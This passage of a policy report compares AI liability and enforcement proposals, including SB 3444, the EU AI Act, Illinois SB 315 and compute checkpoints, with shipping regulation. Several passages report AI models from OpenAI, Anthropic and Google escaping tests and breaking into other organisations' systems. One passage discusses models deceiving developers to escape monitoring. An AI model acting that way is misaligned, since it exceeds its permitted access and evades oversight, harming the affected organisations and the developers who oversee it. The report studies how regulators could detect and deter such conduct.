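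An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective design, failure to warn or broken warranties, or under strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. It would also require foreign providers to register an agent (Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*). The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care on developers and those who deploy their models (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)).

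The strictest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from a group that campaigns on AI risk. It treats frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026), victims could bring class actions, and developers could not use contracts to make others cover their liability. The contract rule would stop a developer from shifting liability to a small customer with few assets, a tactic similar to shipping groups' use of one-ship companies to keep claims away from the parent.

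None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Anthropic presented its own draft safety bill to legislators in October (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new session opens in January 2027 will lapse. The Democrats, who will then control both chambers, are preparing bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026).

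### Liability and reporting

The Trump administration has favoured lawsuits over new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October the White House's AI task force warned developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm.

A month later it changed its approach. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reports that on 12 November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months, because the threat of action was discouraging companies from reporting incidents. The advice concerned penalties from regulators, so it would not stop victims from suing.

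When shipowners had a similar reason to keep head office uninformed, governments made internal reports compulsory under the ISM Code. The task force chose instead to make reporting less damaging for those who report. This may produce more reports in the short term, but it also reduces the penalty for the incident itself.

### Predictability, insurance and investment

Developers have some reason to complain that the current law is unpredictable. American courts have few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Both the developer and the business that deploys a model shape its behaviour. In shipping, by contrast, the oil spill conventions direct claims to the registered owner.

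Uncertainty can also leave victims with too little compensation. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with state legislators on AI liability bills, told Bloomberg that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for three changes to hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

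Predictability is therefore a good argument for clear rules, but not for low limits. Strict liability up to a $20 billion cap would be at least as predictable as SB 3444, under which a developer's liability might depend on whether a jury thought it had been reckless.

The investment argument doesn't support SB 3444 much either. In Hou's model, limited liability was useful when a firm created large benefits for others and the possible harm was moderate. SB 3444 instead left developers liable for moderate harms and removed their liability for catastrophes. Investors may fear a single catastrophic claim most, but limited liability already protects shareholders.

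Insurers' lack of experience with AI losses is a better reason for some kind of limit on liability, although an insurance policy can set its own maximum payout without a legal cap.

### Disasters too large to pay for

Even unlimited liability has little effect on losses that exceed a developer's assets. To address this, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe. The developer would then still have money to pay for the risk it had taken.

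Suppose a model causes an accident that does $10 million of harm but had a 1 percent chance of doing $100 billion, and the developer could pay at most $40 billion (all figures are invented). If the worst had happened, ordinary damages would have left $60 billion unpaid. The court would therefore add 1 percent of that $60 billion, or $600 million, to the $10 million the developer owed for the actual harm.

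American courts might not allow such an award. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the Supreme Court in 2008 cut Exxon's punitive damages from $2.5 billion to about $500 million, roughly equal to the compensation. The court was applying maritime law, but it has also held that the Constitution rarely permits punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. In the example they are 60 times the compensation. The court has sometimes also considered the harm that could have happened, which might leave more room for Weil's proposal.

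A harder problem is that a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never occurred, and experts disagree widely about such risks. The method also fails if a developer's first serious accident is the catastrophe, because there will have been no earlier case in which to punish the developer.

### The nuclear precedent

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes limiting frontier AI developers' liability, using nuclear power as a model. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable for these events, and developers would have to carry insurance. Cristian Trout expects insurers to study the risks closely, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, because they would lose money if a developer was careless.

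In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of large reactors to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool. The total is roughly $16 billion, about 90 times what the London convention would have required of the *Dali*'s owners. Operators owe nothing above that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

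Like the oil spill conventions, this system gives victims a solvent party to claim from, which meets the main objection to SB 3444. It also has the two features of those conventions that Faure and Wang criticise, a cap and channelling. With channelling, only the developer would be liable, so a business would have less reason to be careful about giving an AI agent access to its payment systems. But Trout's plan covers only catastrophic events, so the business would remain liable for ordinary ones.

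A large pool would also be harder to build for AI. The United States has more than 90 commercial reactors to share the cost, but only a handful of frontier AI developers. To match the nuclear total, six developers would each have to promise about $2.7 billion, which the largest could perhaps afford but smaller rivals might not. Nuclear insurers also have little experience of very large claims, because no accident has ever drawn on the shared pool. The nuclear precedent therefore shows that an industry can operate with such a system, but not how well the system would work after a disaster.

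### What insurers will cover

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. An insurer that adopts them can refuse to pay when a customer's chatbot or image generator causes harm. In October the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that AI exclusions could create uncertainty, Insurance Journal reported. New AI laws are raising more questions about coverage, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026).

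In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer specialist cover, through a company called Armilla, for businesses whose AI tools make costly mistakes. Such policies mainly help the companies that use AI.

AI developers themselves appear to have little insurance cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the smallest property loss that SB 3444 would have counted as a critical harm. The *Dali*'s insurers could pay about ten times OpenAI's reported maximum for a single accident.

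Defenders of a limit can cite this shortage to argue that developers should not owe sums that nobody will insure. But victims need compulsory insurance most when developers do not buy enough voluntarily, and requiring it would give insurers a reason to offer more. However, a required minimum far above what insurers would sell would in effect ban frontier development by any company that could not guarantee the sum itself.

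### What tankers can and cannot tell legislators

The P&I clubs kept insuring tanker owners after the Oil Pollution Act, and few owners left American trade altogether, which is a reason to doubt warnings that higher liability will make insurance impossible. This is weaker evidence for AI, because its insurers lack the decades of claims that the clubs used to set their prices.

Tanker owners also responded to the act by dividing their fleets into one-ship companies. Under a law like the CLAIM Act, developers might similarly put their riskiest products in separate companies, unless the law also required insurance or made parent companies liable.

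The record is much less useful for estimating how much a liability shield would reduce spending on safety. SB 3444 concerned only very large disasters, while the fall in tanker spills was mostly a fall in accidents too small for a cap to matter.

Courts have not settled who is responsible for an autonomous agent, so past awards are of little help in estimating how much liability a legal shield would remove from AI developers. Stanciuc reports that lawsuits are already testing the question, but courts will have to decide more of them before anyone can measure the shield's effect.

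## Which enforcement designs from shipping could work on AI developers?

Port inspectors have power over ships because ships have to enter ports. AI developers also need things that governments can control, mainly customers and data centres. A rule about sales can apply to a public chatbot wherever its developer is incorporated, but it may not cover a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

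### A large market as the port

The European Union's AI Act is the closest equivalent to port-state control. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explains that the Act covers foreign companies that place a model on the EU market, and some whose AI systems run elsewhere but produce output used in the EU. Foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU. The failed 1986 treaty on ship registration would have required something similar of shipowners.

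Parts of the act take effect at different times. In the table, "general-purpose models" means models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
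| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the provider to correct problems and have the model taken off the market (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). According to the law firm Sorainen, a July 2026 regulation sets out how the Commission can test models through an API, the connection other software uses to reach them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million.

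*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to restrict market access, which is the nearest thing to detaining a ship. It is weaker in that a model barred from the European market, unlike a detained ship, can still earn money elsewhere.

The AI Office also knows less than a port authority does. Port authorities can see which ships have arrived, and pilots must report any that look unsafe. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could give it some of the warnings that ports get from pilots.

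The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It has only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, whereas Europe carries out thousands of ship inspections each year. The unit's technical skill probably matters more than its size.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the office found insufficient. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against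 both as early as December, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026).

A market-access rule works only while the market is worth more to a developer than the cost of complying. A developer that makes €2 billion a year in Europe will comply if doing so costs €200 million (the figures are invented). But if it also had to delay its models worldwide, at a cost of €3 billion, and could not sell Europe a separate version, it would do better to leave. The EU can therefore impose fairly expensive rules on what developers sell there, but it has less power over what they do elsewhere.

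### Certifying whole countries

Ports give ships from countries outside a treaty no more favourable treatment than other ships. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a tougher version for AI, called jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would certify countries that enforce a common safety standard, rather than certifying companies. Members would ban imports of goods made using uncertified countries' AI, and could also stop selling AI chips to those countries. The plan borrows partly from the International Maritime Organization, which audits its member states but cannot punish those that fail.

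The import ban would be hard to apply to ordinary goods because a customs officer cannot tell whether the designer of a chair used an uncertified model, whereas a port inspector can examine the ship itself. The ban would be easier to apply to AI services, because the buyer usually knows who provides them.

Grading countries by results would also be difficult. The Paris MoU needs at least 30 inspections to grade a flag, but most countries have no frontier developer, so the certifying body could not calculate anything like a detention rate. It would have to judge each country by its laws and the quality of its regulators, and open registries can look respectable by those criteria while supervising ships badly.

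The main difficulty is that most frontier developers are in the United States. If the United States refused to join, members would have to give up American AI or abandon the rule. Ports rarely face such a choice, because if they turn away ships from one registry, ships from another can carry the cargo. Certification is more promising for stopping a new haven from attracting developers, since members would lose little by refusing to trade AI with a country that had just entered the business. Even then, excluded developers might sell to each other's countries, as the shadow fleet's owners do.

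### Data centres as checkpoints

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the companies supplying this computing power do some of the enforcement. They would verify their customers' identities, record how much computing each one uses, and cut off those that break the rules. Similarly, governments already rely on airlines to check passengers' identities and on banks to report suspicious payments.

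Heim and colleagues think the basic checks are feasible because providers already collect much of the information for billing. A provider could probably tell whether a customer was training a large model or only running one. But without access to private code and data, it could not currently tell what data the customer had used or whether they had run a particular safety test. The provider would be in a similar position to a port authority that could see a ship's type and tonnage but not go aboard.

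Providers would also need to share their records. Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among three providers. Each would see only 4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Port authorities dealt with a similar problem by putting their inspection results in a shared database.

Some leading developers own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to these developers, but a developer that supplied its own computing would be keeping records on itself. Those records would be of little use unless a government inspector checked them.

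Heim and colleagues warn that AI work may migrate to countries with less oversight unless many governments adopt the scheme. The risk is greatest with developers that rent their computing power. The United States had started to introduce part of the scheme under an executive order, including reports on foreign customers who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

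### Auditors that developers choose

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 despite strong opposition from the Trump administration (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. From 2028 they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an auditor each year to check that they have complied.

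California and New York have laws similar to Illinois's, but without the audit. The other differences are mostly small. For instance, New York defines a catastrophe as harm to 100 people, while California and Illinois use 50. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a de facto national standard because developers want to sell in all three states. OpenAI has endorsed this approach and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState.

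Developers choose and pay their auditors, just as shipowners choose and pay classification societies. To limit this conflict of interest, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But these rules don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The act has no equivalent of the IACS rule that a ship's outstanding repairs remain due when it changes society, although a new auditor could ask to see the last report.

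Strict classification societies keep customers because insurers and others value their certificates, but strict AI auditors would mostly lack that advantage. Few insurers cover frontier developers, and outsiders may struggle to tell which auditors are strict because developers can redact the published reports. Even Illinois normally receives a redacted copy. The state could help by approving auditors itself or assigning them to developers.

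A developer could also pass a strict audit under the act and still put the public at risk, because it writes its own safety plan. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed that plan and met the act's other requirements, such as publishing a report on each new model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency laws as the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a reasonable argument for letting developers write the first plans. But rules on tanker equipment worked well partly because surveyors could check every ship against the same requirement, and auditors cannot do that when each developer writes its own plan.

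The penalties are also small. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company subject to the audit, and up to $3 million for later ones. Developers may worry more about the audit report itself. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audits could become "roadmaps for regulators" and supply evidence for lawsuits. These risks make a critical audit more of a deterrent, but they also give developers another reason to look for a lenient auditor.

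### Rules on the company instead of the model

Governments used to regulate mainly the ship. The ISM Code added rules for the company that operates it, because a sound ship can become dangerous if the company neglects it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a similar case for AI. It proposes applying frontier rules to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development, instead of to models above a certain size.

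One of their reasons is that size is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models. A California bill vetoed that year used the 10^26 threshold and would almost certainly not have covered it. Such models improve when they have more computing power to work through a question, and a threshold based on training does not count that power.

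Another reason to regulate developers rather than individual models is that some dangers do not come from any particular model. A developer might fail to protect a technique that would let a foreign government build powerful models, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue against rules that apply only once a model shows dangerous behaviour, because developers would have a reason not to look for it, much as shipowners once benefited under the American liability cap from not knowing about defects.

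Shipping suggests a problem with Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, because owners can divide a company more easily than a ship. They mention regulating groups of related companies, but their sample wording counts the spending of a single "individual or entity". A group could therefore spend $900 million on research through each of two subsidiaries and stay below the threshold. The Illinois act avoids this by adding together the revenue of affiliated companies.

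A spending threshold also misses a small company that does something dangerous cheaply, for example by modifying a model that someone else paid to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly accept this gap, since they want regulators to concentrate on the largest developers and do not propose abolishing other rules.

### One developer under several laws

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in revenue incorporates in a country with almost no AI rules, trains a model in a rented data centre in a second country, and sells access to it in the EU and Illinois. The model is large enough to fall under the strictest rules in both places. The table shows who could act against the developer, and what would change if it released the model's weights or used the model only inside the company.

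| Who could act | Online service | Downloadable weights | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of incorporation | Could, but is lenient | Could, but is lenient | Could, but is lenient |
| Country with the data centre | During training | During training, but not after release | While the model trains or runs there |
| EU | Yes, if the developer wants European customers | Can fine the developer but not recall copies | Doubtful |
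| Illinois | Yes | Yes, but copies remain | Only if the developer has some link to the state |

A developer that offers its model as an online service gains very little by incorporating in a lenient country. The EU can demand its documents, test the model and restrict sales. Illinois can require the annual audit and reports of serious incidents. The Illinois act also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, until it has filed a statement naming its owners and a contact. This is a little like registering a ship, but the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. A developer that ignored the rule for a year would owe about $365,000, plus unpaid fees and any other penalties under the act.

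The country that hosts the data centre could also impose conditions on training. It has less leverage over the developer than the EU does, because the developer can rent computing power elsewhere for its next model but cannot replace a market of 450 million people.

If the developer releases the weights, both laws still apply to the release. Under the Illinois law, deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, unless they are classed as posing systemic risk. But if a regulator finds a fault after the release, punishing the developer doesn't remove the danger. Inspections therefore have to come before release, just as surveyors check a tanker's ballast tanks before it sails.

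Afterwards, data centres become more useful as checkpoints, because running thousands of copies at once takes a lot of computing power. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could refuse to run an unlicensed model, though providers could not stop someone from running a few copies on private machines. A developer that gives its models away may also earn less than $500 million, and the Illinois audit would then not apply.

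Internal use is the hardest case. The developer might use the model to design its next one, or to trade on financial markets (an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan). The AI Act's preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. The act also exempts scientific research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers say this exemption covers testing, which would put the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic outside the act. Google has reported a similar incident, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

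The Illinois act is stronger, at least as written. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If a developer sells one model in Illinois and uses another only internally, the duty probably covers both, because the act refers to all of a company's frontier models. A developer with no business in the state could ignore it. This is a good argument for regulating companies, since a state with strict rules can hold a company that sells anything there accountable for what it does in private.

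A developer that sold nothing in any strict market would be like a tanker that trades only between lenient ports. Only the country where it is incorporated and the country that hosts its data centre could easily supervise it. Frontier developers are unlikely to do this for now because they need customers to pay for their computing, though a state could afford to finance a developer without customers.

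### Can anyone inspect a model?

A surveyor can measure the thickness of a ship's steel plate and compare it with the minimum in the rules, but nobody has an equivalent test for an AI model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. A model's safety also depends on the software around it, the people who use it and attacks that nobody has yet tried, so a model that passes a test may be unsafe a few months later.

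Inspectors could start with what is easier to check, such as who has access to the model weights, whether the company logs what its models do, and whether staff can shut a model down. Port inspectors also check equipment and paperwork more than seamanship, and the defects they find help predict accidents. But the evidence for that link comes from hundreds of thousands of ship-years of data, and AI regulators would have to choose their checks without comparable data.

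### Obeying the wording of the law

Developers may also comply with a law in ways that defeat its purpose. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", a mixture of avoidance and evasion, and describe three forms it might take under the AI Act.

- **Staying outside the law's scope.** A company might have a person nominally approve a system's output, then argue that the system is not autonomous enough to count as AI.
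- **Using an exemption.** Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. A developer could likewise call commercial work research.
- **Moving to a milder category.** Chrysler designed a car that counted as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were less strict for trucks.

These are mostly predictions, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little evidence so far of companies doing this under the AI Act. They expect cost to be the main motive, citing an estimate that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems. That sum is trivial for a frontier developer, which would have more reason to use such tactics to avoid delay or keep information private than to save money.

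Inspectors can check a ship's actual condition rather than rely on its papers, which limits one kind of avoision (conduct in the grey area between legal avoidance and illegal evasion). An AI law could similarly define research and internal use by what a model can reach and whom it can harm. A test in which a model could get onto the public internet would then not count as purely internal.

### Learning before a disaster

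Many of shipping's controls, including the Paris MoU and the Oil Pollution Act, followed disasters. If an AI accident could kill thousands of people or be impossible to reverse, regulators should tighten the rules before one happens.

Regulators can learn from smaller failures if they hear about them. Port inspectors record defects on ships that have never had an accident, but the Illinois act requires reports mainly after something has gone badly wrong. Losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke such deception. A developer would probably not have to report an agent that left a test environment and broke into another company's systems, if the agent hurt no one and did not deceive the developer.

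Illinois requires developers to report the incidents it covers within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Regulators would probably learn more from extending this duty to near misses than from shortening the deadline further, because near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

### Will the leading states cooperate?

Port-state control works best when neighbouring countries all apply it, and the countries with the most influence over AI have not agreed to anything similar. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the EU is seeking a global deal after the American midterm elections. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general called for a global framework within a year, and Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which it hopes to negotiate during its G20 presidency in 2027.

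Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Like the Paris Call, the Paris MoU is not a treaty, and it began without the United States. The MoU succeeded because its members could already detain ships under their own laws, and they agreed on when to inspect and how to share the results. The Paris Call's incident alerts could start a shared database, but the Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. A government that received an alert would therefore have no agreed basis for keeping the model off its market.
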